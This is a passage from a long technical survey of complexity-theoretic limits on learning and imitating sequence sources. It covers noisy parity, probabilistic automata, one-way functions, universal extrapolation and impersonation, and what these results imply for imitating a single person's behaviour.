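Their main hardness result (Theorem 5.3) shows that no polynomial-time learner can come close to this, even with only two possible tokens. No such learner can keep its error within a factor of e^((log M)^(1−c)) of the best model's error, where M is the larger of d and H, and c is any positive constant. This factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of M. The learner may output any program that continues a given text, not just a model from the class. The result assumes a strong form of the noisy parity assumption, in which even some programs with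 more than polynomial time can't tell the labels from coin tosses.

The proof spreads the signal of a noisy parity over all H steps, so each step looks almost uniform. A learner with a much smaller error factor would detect the signal in the whole text and could use it to solve noisy parity.

The theorem doesn't rule out a factor such as the square root of H. For two-token models, the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reduces the factor from about H to H/K, for any constant K, by learning blocks of K tokens together. Its running time rises very steeply with K. The theorem also doesn't apply if the learner can see the source's true probability for each token. That can happen when a developer trains a small model to copy a larger one, but recordings of a person show only what the person did, not how likely each action was.

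### Continuous sources

Simple sources that output numbers, such as pixel values, can also be hard to learn. In *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (2022), Sitan Chen, Jerry Li and Yuanzhi Li studied sources that pass Gaussian noise through a small neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Even when each output depends on only about log d units, where d is the number of noise inputs, no efficient statistical-query algorithm, meaning one that works only from averages, can learn to approximate the source. The theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, but it doesn't cover other kinds of algorithms. These can sometimes succeed where statistical-query algorithms fail, as Gaussian elimination does on noise-free parities.

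A mixture of Gaussians picks one of several bell-shaped clouds at random and draws a point from it. In 2021, Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved that estimating the density of mixtures with about √n clouds in n dimensions is hard, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard for quantum computers. Such a mixture can look like a single round cloud in every direction except a secret one, along which it splits into thin parallel layers. In 2022, Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan extended the hardness result to mixtures where the number of clouds is any fixed positive power of n, assuming that learning with errors is hard. Learning with errors is a relative of noisy parity that uses arithmetic with larger numbers and adds small errors to the labels.

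Both results are about evaluators, since estimating a density means computing probabilities. Researchers are also actively attacking lattice problems. *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026) reports a new quantum algorithm for a structured version of learning with errors, but it beats the best known attacks only for keys far larger than those in use.

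### Conditions that make learning possible again

Automata become learnable if their states are different enough. Balle, Castro and Gavaldà describe the usual condition in *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata*. Each state gives a probability to every complete string that the automaton might write from that point on, and the difference between two states is the largest gap between their probabilities for the same string. The distinguishability μ is a lower bound on this difference for every pair of states. Dana Ron and colleagues showed that automata without loops can be learned in time polynomial in 1/μ, the number of states and the usual quantities. Alexander Clark and Franck Thollard extended this to automata with loops, where the time also depends on the average length of the strings.

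These algorithms collect the source's outputs after different beginnings and treat two beginnings as the same state if the continuations look alike. They fail on the two-track automaton with 1,000 bits. After the first bit, the even and odd tracks each spread their probability over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ continuations, and the probabilities they give any one continuation differ by at most about 10⁻³⁰¹. The total variation distance between the two tracks is 0.8, but an observer needs to know S to see the difference.

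For a person, the condition would mean that every state of mind that affects later behavior soon noticeably changes how often they give some specific, fairly common response. Someone who has privately decided to turn down a job might answer "I'll get back to you" 30% of the time, compared with 5% for someone still undecided, and that difference is easy to detect. But any exact long email is unlikely, so applying the condition to a real person would require a version that compares short openings instead of complete messages.

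Balle and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that learns only from such comparisons and from ordinary averages needs more than (1/μ)^c queries for every c below 1. Their hard examples are noise-free parities, which Gaussian elimination learns easily. A small μ therefore shows that this family of algorithms will fail, but other methods may still learn the source.

Mossel and Roch found an efficient algorithm for learning hidden Markov models whose transition probability matrices have determinants well away from zero. The parity model violates this condition. Two of its hidden states on the same track that differ only in the last bit written lead to exactly the same next states, so its matrix has two identical rows and a determinant of zero. Roughly, the condition requires each hidden state to affect what happens next in its own way. A bookkeeper who silently keeps a running total and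 uses it only in the last line of the month's accounts could violate it.

Low noise can also make learning easier. Kearns and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for sources whose output bits are exact parities of a few hidden coins. It outputs a program that can both sample and compute probabilities. With a little noise, the difficulty of learning is less clear. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (2025) shows that a noise rate of about (log n)²/n is insecure if the inputs are fixed in advance and an attacker has unlimited time to prepare for them. A person who answers questions from a fixed list by following a rule with very few mistakes would resemble this case more than the standard one.

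Learning is also feasible when the hidden rule depends on only a few facts. If S has at most three of 1,000 positions, a computer can quickly check all of the about 166 million possible sets of three. Blum and colleagues' algorithm runs in polynomial time when S lies within the first log n × log log n bits or so, which is about 33 bits for n = 1,000. Anyone who claims on these grounds that a person's habits are learnable has to argue that each habit depends on few enough circumstances, and that the learner's data record them.

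Kearns and colleagues also gave an algorithm for learning a source that picks one of k fixed strings and flips each of its bits with probability p. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in n, 2^k and 1/(1 − 2p)^k. With ten strings and 10% noise, the last two quantities are 1,024 and about 9. A clerk who sends out slightly varied copies of ten standard letters roughly fits this description. With 100 standard letters, 2^k is about 10³⁰, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

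## Checking the cryptographic assumptions, and what follows if they fail

Almost every hardness result so far rests on an assumption that nobody has proved. Even proving that a one-way function exists would also prove that P differs from NP, which is an open problem. A one-way function must be quick to compute, so checking that an input produces a given output is quick. If P equalled NP, finding such an input would be quick too, and no function would be one-way.

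When an assumption fails, usually only the proof of hardness is lost, and the problem may still be hard for some other reason. Much more would follow for learning in general if one-way functions did not exist. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, concluded that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". Universal extrapolation means efficiently continuing a sequence produced by any unknown fast program, with nearly the right probabilities. No efficient algorithm can do this if one-way functions exist, but if they don't, some efficient algorithm can do it for typical sequences.

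Even beyond polynomial time, the average time extrapolation takes is polynomially related to the average time needed to invert the hardest one-way function. If that function is moderately hard to invert, extrapolation is moderately hard too. This relation also holds separately for each range of input lengths. One-way functions could in principle be secure at some lengths and easy to invert at others, and extrapolation would then be feasible only at the lengths where inversion is easy.

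Impagliazzo and Levin sketched the argument and left the details for a later version. Hirahara and Nanashima wrote out the first full proof in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023).

### Solomonoff's predictor

The method goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a way to predict a sequence without knowing its source. He modeled the sequence as the output of a general-purpose computer running a program written by coin tosses. Any particular s-bit program has probability 2⁻ˢ, so short programs are more likely than long ones. To predict the next symbol, the method takes every program whose output begins with the sequence so far, and weights the symbol each one prints next by that program's probability.

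Suppose the true source is a program of s bits. The coin tosses produce that program with probability about 2⁻ˢ, and the computer then behaves exactly like the source. The predictor therefore gives every record at least about 2⁻ˢ times its true probability, so encoding a record with the predictor's probabilities takes at most s extra bits, plus a constant. By the chain rule, the KL divergences at all the steps add up to at most that many bits, however long the record gets. Impagliazzo and Levin note that if the source uses no randomness, the number of wrong predictions is also at most about the length of its shortest program.

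For example, suppose the source's program is 10,000 bits long, and ignore the constant. Over a million symbols, the average excess loss is at most 0.01 bits per symbol, but the total can still be as large as 10,000 bits, which is far too much to show that the whole history resembles the source's. Because the bound on the total is fixed, the bound on the average loss per stretch falls as the record grows. With a record of about 1.4 billion symbols, it guarantees an average total variation distance of at most 0.05 for a randomly chosen stretch of a thousand symbols.

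No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because some programs run forever without printing anything and no general procedure can identify them all. Stopping every program after t steps solves this problem, and the same bound then holds for every source that runs well within t steps. But trying all the coin sequences still takes exponential time. Impagliazzo and Levin saw that an algorithm for inverting functions would avoid this search.

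### Continuing a sequence with an inverter

The time-limited computer is a fast function that takes a coin sequence and outputs whatever the resulting program prints. If no one-way functions exist, some efficient algorithm inverts this function on typical outputs, and the extrapolator uses that algorithm as follows.

1. Give the inverter the record so far. It returns a coin sequence that would have made the computer print that record.

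2. Run the computer on that coin sequence until it has printed the record, and then let it continue.

3. Output the next symbols that it prints.

The inverter has to choose almost uniformly among all the coin sequences that fit the record. Suppose the computer first tosses a coin. On heads, it prints fresh coin tosses. On tails, it tosses three coins and prints the resulting pattern over and over. The record so far is 101101. Heads leads to this record with probability 1/2 × 1/64 = 1/128, and tails with probability 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. A random coin sequence that fits is eight times as likely to come from the repeating pattern as from fresh tosses. The next bit is therefore 1 with probability 8/9 + 1/18, or about 94%. An inverter that always returned a sequence starting with heads would return one that fits, but it would predict 1 only half the time.

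Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had already solved this problem in 1989. They proved that if efficient algorithms can find some input that produces a given output, for every candidate one-way function, then efficient algorithms can also choose nearly at random among all such inputs.

Impagliazzo and Levin's version estimates probabilities instead of drawing a continuation directly. The algorithm uses a random formula to turn short strings into long coin sequences, and uses the inverter to find the shortest string whose sequence prints the record. If a random coin sequence prints the record with probability 2⁻ᵏ, about one of the 2ᵏ strings of length k should lead to it. For at least two thirds of the formulas, the length of the shortest string is within 3 of k. Comparing such estimates for the record followed by 0 and the record followed by 1 gives the probabilities for the next bit,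 if the estimates are accurate enough. Impagliazzo and Levin stated, without giving the full proof, that an efficient algorithm can make the estimates accurate to any small relative error on typical records.

### Why some records cost more

The inverter works only on typical outputs, and a particular record might not be typical. Hirahara and Nanashima, building on work by Luis Antunes and Lance Fortnow, measure this risk by the record's computational depth. Let p be the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses prints the record within t steps. The depth is log₂(1/p) minus the length of the shortest program that prints the record with no time limit.

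A thousand random bits have a depth near zero, because no program much shorter than a thousand bits prints them, with or without a time limit. A thousand zeros also have a depth near zero, because a short, fast program prints them. If a 200-bit program takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps to print a thousand bits, then 200 bits are enough to describe them when there is no time limit. But if no faster method exists, a program that must finish soon has to contain the bits themselves, so the depth is about 800.

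The extrapolator's running time grows exponentially with depth because deeper records require an inverter that fails less often. We can reduce the inverter's total probability of failure to any δ in time polynomial in 1/δ. Someone with unlimited time could run the inverter on every possible record and list those on which it fails. These records have total probability at most δ, so we can describe a record of probability p by its place on the list, using about log₂(1/δ) fewer bits than log₂(1/p). Every record on the list therefore has a depth of at least about log₂(1/δ). If δ is slightly below 2 to the power −depth, our record can't be on the list, and the running time is polynomial in 2 to the power of the depth.

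Fast programs almost never produce deep records. The probability that a program running for t steps prints something with a depth above k is at most t × 2⁻ᵏ, up to a constant factor. For a million steps and a depth of 60, t × 2⁻ᵏ is about one in a trillion. The extrapolator is therefore efficient on nearly everything that a short, fast program produces, even if the program first picks a secret at random and then uses it. But a much slower process may have put a deep secret in the source. Exponentially many strings have a depth proportional to their length, and if the secret is one of them, the extrapolator may be no better than brute force.

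### Learning typical sources

Distribution learning is a special case of extrapolation in which the symbols are independent samples. Hirahara and Nanashima proved the equivalence described earlier, that one-way functions exist if and only if distribution learning is hard on average. Their result is for learners that may output any sampler.

They also proved the equivalence for a task much closer to imitating a person, which Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2006. Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages, and each may change their internal state as they do. Eve sees the messages but not the secret. At some stage she must produce Bob's next message with nearly the right probabilities, so that Alice can't tell it came from Eve.

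If one-way functions do not exist, Eve can efficiently learn to imitate Bob. With a secret of s bits, she needs to watch a number of messages proportional to s/(ε²δ) to imitate him to within total variation distance ε, except with probability δ. Naor and Rothblum's version needed a number proportional to s/(ε⁴δ²), which is a thousand times larger when both ε and δ are 0.1. It also assumed that Eve knew the programs Alice and Bob were running. In the 2023 version, she knows only the messages, and she can take over at a stage picked at random.

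The guarantee covers one message that follows a genuine history. If Eve keeps writing as Bob, each new message follows her own earlier ones, and the errors can add up. With an error of 0.01 per message, there is no guarantee after a hundred messages. She can keep the total small by watching longer, but halving the error requires observing four times as many messages.

The same method can estimate the probability of a given next outcome, but only to within a fixed additive error. An additive error of 0.01 is too large to distinguish something a person does once in a million occasions from something they never do. Reducing the error to one in a million is possible in principle, but the computation required grows polynomially with the inverse of the error, which here is a million.

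### Learning every source

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, removed the exponential dependence on depth under a stronger assumption. They assume a fast algorithm that takes any string and time limit and estimates the length of the shortest program that prints the string within that limit. The estimate may be as low as the length of the shortest program with no time limit, and it may exceed the time-limited length by a small logarithmic term. Such an algorithm would break every one-way function, but nobody knows whether it must exist if no one-way functions exist.

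The new learner splits the past into two parts. The older part becomes "advice", a file that the coin-tossed program may read freely. The inverter has to explain only the most recent part, the "context". The program can copy deep material that appeared earlier in the record instead of computing it again.

If the context is very short, the learner doesn't need an inverter. With 20 bits of context, it can run random programs on the advice until one prints the right 20 bits, which takes about a million tries, up to a constant factor. Longer contexts need the inverter, and the proof uses a chain rule for depth to show that most of them are shallow. The rule cuts the record into blocks and measures each block's depth given the blocks before it. These depths add up to at most the depth of the whole record plus a logarithmic term for each block. A source with a program of s bits almost never produces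 a record much deeper than s. So when the record has many more blocks than s, the average block is shallow, and the inverter can handle it in polynomial time.

This learner works for every source that runs within t steps, including sources with deep secrets, but it can need a very long running time or a very large number of rounds. One version needs a number of rounds proportional to s/(ε²δ), which is close to the minimum for any learner, but its running time is t to a power proportional to 1/δ. Another version runs in polynomial time in every parameter but needs about s × n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) rounds, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, where n is the number of bits in each symbol. With 100-bit symbols and with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 10¹⁵ rounds for each bit of the source's program. This polynomial-time guarantee couldn't support a claim about one person's recorded behaviour, even if the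 assumption were true.

The same paper contains a result that needs no assumption. It concerns describing a long binary text in blocks of fixed length, each by a fast program that can read the earlier blocks. A source is compressible if, for any small constant, some block length makes the total description exceed the source's entropy by at most that constant times the length of the text. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that a source is compressible exactly when some efficient algorithm predicts its next bit to within any constant error at most positions. They also gave a fixed series of algorithms, one of which matches this performance on any source for which an efficient predictor exists, though its large constant factors may make it too slow for practical use. So whether or not one-way functions exist, some sources are efficiently predictable, and a particular source is one of them exactly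 when fast programs can compress its output nearly to its entropy.

### Five learning tasks in order

Goldberg and colleagues arrange five learning tasks from the most to the least demanding.

| Task | What the learner sees | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | A sequence so far, from any short, fast program | The next block, with nearly the right probabilities, at most positions |
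| Distribution learning | Independent samples from any short, fast program | A sampler for nearly the same distribution |
| Agnostic learning | Inputs with labels that may be noisy or follow no rule | A rule that predicts labels almost as well as the best small circuit |
| PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning with queries | Inputs labelled by a small circuit, plus the labels of any inputs it asks about | A rule that is right on nearly all inputs |
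| Heuristic learning | Inputs labelled by a circuit that a fast program picked | Predictions slightly better than chance, on average |

An efficient method for any task in the table yields one for every task below it. An extrapolator can learn distributions because a program that runs the source m times is only slightly longer than the source. The learner collects up to m samples, stopping at a random point, and runs the extrapolator on them to generate the next one. The resulting sampler is the extrapolator with the collected samples built in.

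Xiao's theorem provides the step from distribution learning to agnostic learning. An extrapolator also needs a small change to work as an agnostic learner, as Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 paper illustrates. If a label is 1 with probability 2/3, an extrapolator outputs 1 with probability 2/3 and matches the true label only 5/9 of the time, while always answering 1 would match it 2/3 of the time. The agnostic learner therefore runs the extrapolator many times and gives the most common answer.

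PAC learning is the special case of agnostic learning in which some small circuit gets every label right. The last step, from PAC learning to heuristic learning, is less direct because a heuristic learner can't query labels. But a PAC learner would break every pseudorandom function, which would mean that one-way functions and pseudorandom generators don't exist either. A 1993 argument by Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton then turns the ability to break generators into a heuristic learner.

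If one-way functions exist, even heuristic learning is impossible, and therefore so are the other four. Claiming that an efficient learner can imitate every fast program therefore implies that all standard cryptography is insecure. The weaker claims in this table imply the same, because even a small advantage over guessing, averaged over the sources that a fast program picks, is enough to break a pseudorandom function.

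The four most demanding tasks are also impossible under a weaker assumption, the existence of an auxiliary-input one-way function. This is a family of functions, each with a public label, such that every efficient inverter fails on some members of the family. Different inverters may fail on different members, so there may be no single member that is safe against all of them, and the family is not enough for cryptography. But a learner guaranteed to succeed on every source would have to invert every member. The 1994 theorem would therefore still hold if usable cryptography did not exist, as long as such a family did.

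### Heuristica and Pessiland

If one-way functions don't exist, the consequences depend on which of Impagliazzo's hypothetical worlds we live in. In Heuristica, where NP problems are easy on typical instances, the assumption behind the 2025 learner holds, so an efficient algorithm could learn every distribution that a fast program can sample from. Before the 2025 paper, nobody knew whether this was true in Heuristica.

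Pessiland is so named because it would have neither secure encryption nor fast general-purpose heuristics for NP problems. But since it has no one-way functions, all the average-case learning results above would hold there, so Hirahara and Nanashima suggested calling it "Learnabilica". They describe a world where weather forecasts and recommendation systems work extremely well. As far as anyone knows, though, learning there would be efficient only for sources with shallow secrets.

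Nobody has ruled out Pessiland, the world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) narrows the question to a gap between two levels of accuracy in a single task. The task is to estimate the length of the shortest program that agrees with most of a set of labelled examples. A parameter ℓ measures how many bits of advice a sampler needs to produce the examples. Estimating the length to within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ is hard on average exactly when NP is hard on average. Estimating it to within a constant multiple of ℓ is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. Pessiland is therefore the world in which the first estimate is hard and the second is easy. The gap is numerically small, but the paper gives evidence that closing it will take new ideas, because its hardness proof already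 reaches the best factor that seems possible.

If someone closed the gap, a failure of one-way functions would make NP easy on average. Even this might not be enough for the 2025 learner, which needs algorithms that may give no answer on some instances but never give a wrong one. Nobody has proved that such algorithms exist whenever there are algorithms that are occasionally wrong.

### Comparing the assumptions

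If one assumption implies another, it is the stronger of the two and can fail in more ways. The existence of some one-way function is the weakest of the usual cryptographic assumptions. Private-key encryption, message authentication codes, digital signatures and pseudorandom functions each exist exactly when one-way functions do, as *Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography* recalls. Public-key encryption implies one-way functions, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true. The theorems about general sources could therefore hold even if every public-key system failed.

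Each specific assumption implies that a one-way function exists. For noisy parity, the function takes a secret set, many random inputs and some random errors, and outputs the inputs with their noisy labels. It is easy to compute, and with enough examples and not too much noise, inverting it would reveal the secret set. Researchers use the specific assumptions because they imply that simpler sources, such as small automata and Gaussian mixtures, are hard to learn. Nobody knows how to prove this from the existence of a one-way function alone.

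| Assumption | What it makes hard | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Some one-way function exists | Learning general sources, and next-token prediction of f(X) followed by X | Still holds if some function resists quantum inversion |
| Noisy parity is hard | Learning automata, hidden Markov models and linear recurrent networks | No fast quantum attack known |
| Learning with errors, on unstructured lattices, is hard | Computing densities for mixtures of Gaussians | No fast quantum attack known |
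| Factoring, RSA or quadratic residuosity is hard | Evaluating the Hidden Coin family, and learning regular languages from next-symbol labels | Shor's algorithm breaks all three |

A learner with a quantum computer could factor N and recognise the squares, which would make the Hidden Coin family easy to evaluate. Sweke and colleagues and Pirnay and colleagues used the same weakness to construct families of distributions that a quantum learner can learn but a classical learner cannot, if the underlying number-theoretic problem is hard for classical computers. The general theorem, however, also applies to quantum learners, as long as some one-way function resists quantum computers.

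*Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography* shows that if the source itself runs on a quantum computer, the right assumption is instead the existence of one-way puzzles. A fast quantum program can produce such a puzzle together with an answer, but no fast quantum program given only the puzzle can find an acceptable answer. Checking an answer may take unlimited time, so these puzzles may be easier to obtain than one-way functions. They exist exactly when quantum sources are hard on average to learn "properly", meaning that the learner must output a source from the given family. Nobody knows whether the equivalence also holds for learners that may output any program.

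The paper also considers a learner that must come close, in KL divergence, to the best model in a family that does not contain the source. For quantum models, this is hard in the worst case exactly when quantum computers cannot efficiently solve every problem in PP, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. This assumption is weaker than the existence of one-way puzzles, but it suffices because the learner's task is more demanding.

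### What new attacks change

AI systems found several cryptographic weaknesses in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard. Neither attack affected systems in use.

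In November, Anthropic published the lattice results mentioned earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that they affect structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes cryptography more efficient. The new quantum algorithm attacks some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows like n raised to some power of log n. Anthropic reported no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthened the theory behind them. The hardness results for Gaussian mixtures use unstructured lattices, so this attack doesn't affect them.

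In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography now used online while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said the flaws do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

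The post-quantum standards use different mathematics from the older public-key systems, most of which rest on factoring or related problems. The statement doesn't say whether factoring is affected. Until the details are public, readers should treat hardness results based on factoring, RSA or quadratic residuosity as less secure than before. Results based on noisy parity or on general one-way functions are safer.

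The 1994 theorem assumes only that some one-way function exists, so breaking a particular algorithm removes one candidate without refuting the assumption. Levin described an explicit function that is one-way if any function is, so refuting the assumption would mean inverting that function and therefore every other candidate. No attack announced so far comes close to that.

Many attacks also weaken a problem without invalidating the asymptotic theorems based on it. An attack that cuts the work of finding a 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹⁰⁰ steps matters to a cryptographer, but the theorem fails only if an attack runs in polynomial time as keys grow. Quasi-polynomial attacks are slower than that, so a problem with only quasi-polynomial security could still be used to prove that no polynomial-time learner exists. The margin at practical sizes would be much smaller, however. At n = 1,000, n^(log₂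 n) is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

Results that assume more than polynomial hardness are more vulnerable to better attacks. Rohatgi and colleagues' theorem about imperfect model classes needs noisy parity to resist some algorithms that take longer than polynomial time, and Arnon and colleagues' counterexample for insertion models needs very strong one-way functions. A faster attack on the relevant problem could invalidate those results without affecting the 1994 theorem. Statements about fixed sizes are also vulnerable. The example with 128-bit keys assumed that full AES is secure, and it would need a different cipher if someone broke AES.

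Breaking one cipher does not provide a general method of imitation. An attack on RSA exploits the arithmetic of RSA, so it would help a learner only with sources that contain RSA. Universal extrapolation requires a method that inverts every fast function on typical outputs, including functions that nobody has written down. Recent attacks on cryptography therefore support a claim of near-exact imitation only if they apply to something in the source being imitated.

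## Carrying the theorem over to one person

The 1994 theorem is about a family of sources, one for each key. No such theorem can hold for a single source, because a learner could have that source built in. Suppose Bob answers challenge numbers with codes he computes from a 128-bit key. A learner that always outputs a sampler containing Bob's key reproduces his answers exactly. If some fast program could produce a person's behaviour, a learner with that program built in also exists, even if nobody can write it down.

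Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions, which shorten strings of any length to a fixed length. A hash function is useful when nobody can find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. But there are more inputs than outputs, so collisions exist, and so does a short program that prints one. Rogaway (2007) argues in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that a hash function is secure because people don't know any such program. His theorems therefore give an explicit procedure for turning a known attack on a protocol built on the hash function into a collision.

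The same approach works for Bob. The claim "no efficient program imitates Bob" is false, but the proof for samplers shows how anyone with a program that closely imitates Bob's codes can use it to forge valid codes that Bob never issued. This result needs no family of distributions, and it doesn't rule out such a program.

We can conclude that a learner will fail only if, as far as it knows, Bob could be any of a range of people. In an example from Xiao, a learner has to work out from pieces of music whether to compose like Beethoven or like John Lennon. This is easy because the learner can try both and keep the one that fits. Trying every candidate is feasible for much longer lists too. About 2³³ people are alive, so a learner with an accurate program for each of them could check them all against Bob's record. But nobody has that list, and without it the learner has to consider everyone Bob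 might have been. The argument works only if these possible people differ in some hidden respect, the cryptographic key, that has too many possible values to try.

### Which people the learner has to handle

The strongest claim is that a learner can imitate everyone. A single failure refutes it, even on a person unlike anyone who has ever lived.

A more modest claim is that the learner can imitate most people. Average-case hardness bears on this claim, but that hardness can be mild. Under the definition in *Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography*, the share of sources on which every efficient learner fails can be as small as one over a polynomial, so learning can be hard in this sense even if an efficient learner succeeds 99% of the time.

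*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that cryptographic assumptions prove more than a worst-case result needs, because they give a distribution of targets that are hard on average. The paper instead uses NP-hardness to derive limits on learners restricted in both time and data. Such a result bears on the claim about everyone, but it doesn't show that typical people are hard to imitate.

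Average-case hardness applies to a real population only to the extent that the population resembles the random draw in the theorem. If one person in a hundred has a random key that affects what they write, an efficient learner fails on nearly all of those people and might succeed on the other 99%. The theorem doesn't establish whether people have such keys, which is a question about human behaviour.

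A third claim covers a learner that already knows a great deal about people in general, as a language model does after training on the writing of millions of people. The eavesdropper Eve in Naor and Rothblum's *Learning to Impersonate* is in that position. She knows how Bob's secret was generated and how he uses it, but not the secret itself. If one-way functions exist, she still can't efficiently learn to imitate every efficient Bob.

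General knowledge reduces the number of possible secrets. In Naor and Rothblum's bounds, the size of the secret can be measured by its entropy given what Eve knows at the start. A four-digit PIN has at most 13.3 bits. A password that follows common habits might have 30 bits for someone who knows those habits, and a computer can try 2³⁰ (about a billion) guesses. A random 128-bit key still has 128 bits, however much Eve knows about people.

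Eve is again limited by computation rather than data. Qian and Zhandry (2026) explain in *Impersonating Quantum Secrets over Classical Channels* that each message, given the earlier ones, either reveals something about the key or is nearly independent of it, in which case Eve can predict the message without the key. The messages can reveal at most 128 bits about a 128-bit key, which is an average of about 0.007 bits per message over 18,000 messages. By Pinsker's inequality, an Eve with unlimited computing power could therefore predict the messages with an average total variation distance of at most 0.05 from their true distributions.

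Even this Eve can fail if Bob's key contains a date. If Bob secretly plans to behave differently from message t onwards, Eve cannot tell from the earlier messages whether the change comes at t or one message later. Qian and Zhandry observe that an n-bit key can hold only about n such triggers, so Eve can start imitating him at a random point in a much longer history and will probably miss them. Her imitation is then reliable only for a limited number of messages, after which she may reach the next trigger.

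Naor and Rothblum also had to choose what counts as success. If Bob tossed a coin last night, wrote the result in a private notebook and will act on it today, Eve cannot learn the result from any amount of past observation. They therefore compare Eve's prediction with that of someone who knows Bob's original secret but has not seen the notebook. Anyone who claims to imitate a person "exactly" must similarly choose what counts as success.

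### Ruling out a guarantee and ruling out a success

Servedio describes hardness results of this kind as ruling out "provably correct and efficient learning algorithms". The theorems exclude a proof that some efficient learner comes close to every efficiently samplable source. A particular network trained on Bob's record could still imitate him very well, because Bob might have no hidden key, his key might be short enough to guess, or he might have pasted it into an email that ended up in the training data.

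A proof about Bob is possible too, provided that it uses some fact about him. You can check a proposed proof by replacing Bob with a program that answers challenges using a secret key and seeing whether the premises still hold. If they all do, the proof would also show how to break the pseudorandom function, so either it contains a mistake or one-way functions don't exist.

Even if a person is a physical system, and a fast program could simulate any physical system, it does not follow that a good imitation is learnable from enough data. Both premises also hold for the bank card, and the 1994 theorem contradicts the conclusion there. The guarantee from Rohatgi and colleagues, for sources built from a known list of features, does not extend to the bank card. No such list of manageable length can cover every key of a secure pseudorandom function, because ordinary training would then break the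 function. To apply the guarantee to Bob, someone would have to show that his behavior can be built from such a list.

### Bayesian imitators with unlimited time

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* gives a guarantee for a single demonstrator with one continuous history. Most earlier theory assumes that the learner can restart the situation many times. The paper gives the example of a sales representative who emails clients, where this assumption fails because a relationship with a client can't be restarted.

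The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. One possible list contains every program that runs in linear time, with a program of length L weighted in proportion to 2^(−L).

1. It updates the weights using Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act.

2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above them. At most 1/α models can pass this test.

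3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives that action, and acts with those probabilities.

4. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

The guarantees depend on w, the prior weight of the true model, and on the number of possible actions A. If α is smaller than w, the true model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is on average at most A(24/w + 12)/α³, so the imitator asks less and less often. Given that the true model is always kept, the paper's KL bound over t steps is, apart from a small constant, t^(2/3) times

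(A(24/w + 12))^(1/3) / (α(1 − α/w)²).

These results assume that the list contains an exact model of the demonstrator, which the paper concedes is unrealistic in many settings. The KL bound also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever performs it. Clients who reply differently once they know they are writing to a machine would violate this assumption. Choosing α also requires estimating w without knowing the true model.

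The bounds are also very large. Because α has to be below w, the bound on asking grows like 1/w⁴, so each additional bit in the demonstrator's program multiplies it by 16. If the only unknown is a 128-bit key, there are two possible actions, and α is a hundredth of w, the bound is about 6 × 10¹⁶¹. The imitator could ask at every step for that many steps without exceeding it.

Actual performance can be much better than the theoretical bound. In the paper's toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator has about half a million candidate models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. The theoretical bound, assuming equal prior weights, is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The example is also easy to compute because each model consists of 12 features with three possible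 values each, and the imitator can update each feature separately.

Watching the demonstrator first can reduce the bounds. If Bob's codes are single bits, each one rules out about half of the remaining keys, so 140 codes almost certainly leave only the correct key. The true model then has a weight near 1. With α at 0.01, the bound on asking falls from 6 × 10¹⁶¹ to about 70 million, and the imitator keeps at most 100 models.

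Nobody can find those models efficiently in general. Finding the key that fits 140 codes is the search whose difficulty protects the cipher. Approximate answers don't avoid this difficulty, because even a small advantage over guessing would break the pseudorandom function. The remaining steps take little computation by comparison, since they only require running a few fast models and comparing their predictions.

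An efficient version could still be cautious and make no mistakes by asking Bob about every new challenge, but it would never ask less often. If it stopped asking, it would get about half of the one-bit codes wrong.

### How much a hidden key costs

Suppose a 10,000-token text contains a 128-bit hash followed by the random 128-bit input that produced it. A next-token predictor that keeps no private notes would have to invert the hash to predict the input, so it can do little better than give each bit a probability of one half. Under the true distribution, the input adds almost no loss, because the hash nearly determines it. The predictor therefore loses about 128 extra bits, or 0.0128 bits per token over the whole text. If the rest of the text carries about 1 bit per token, this raises the total loss by only 1.3%.

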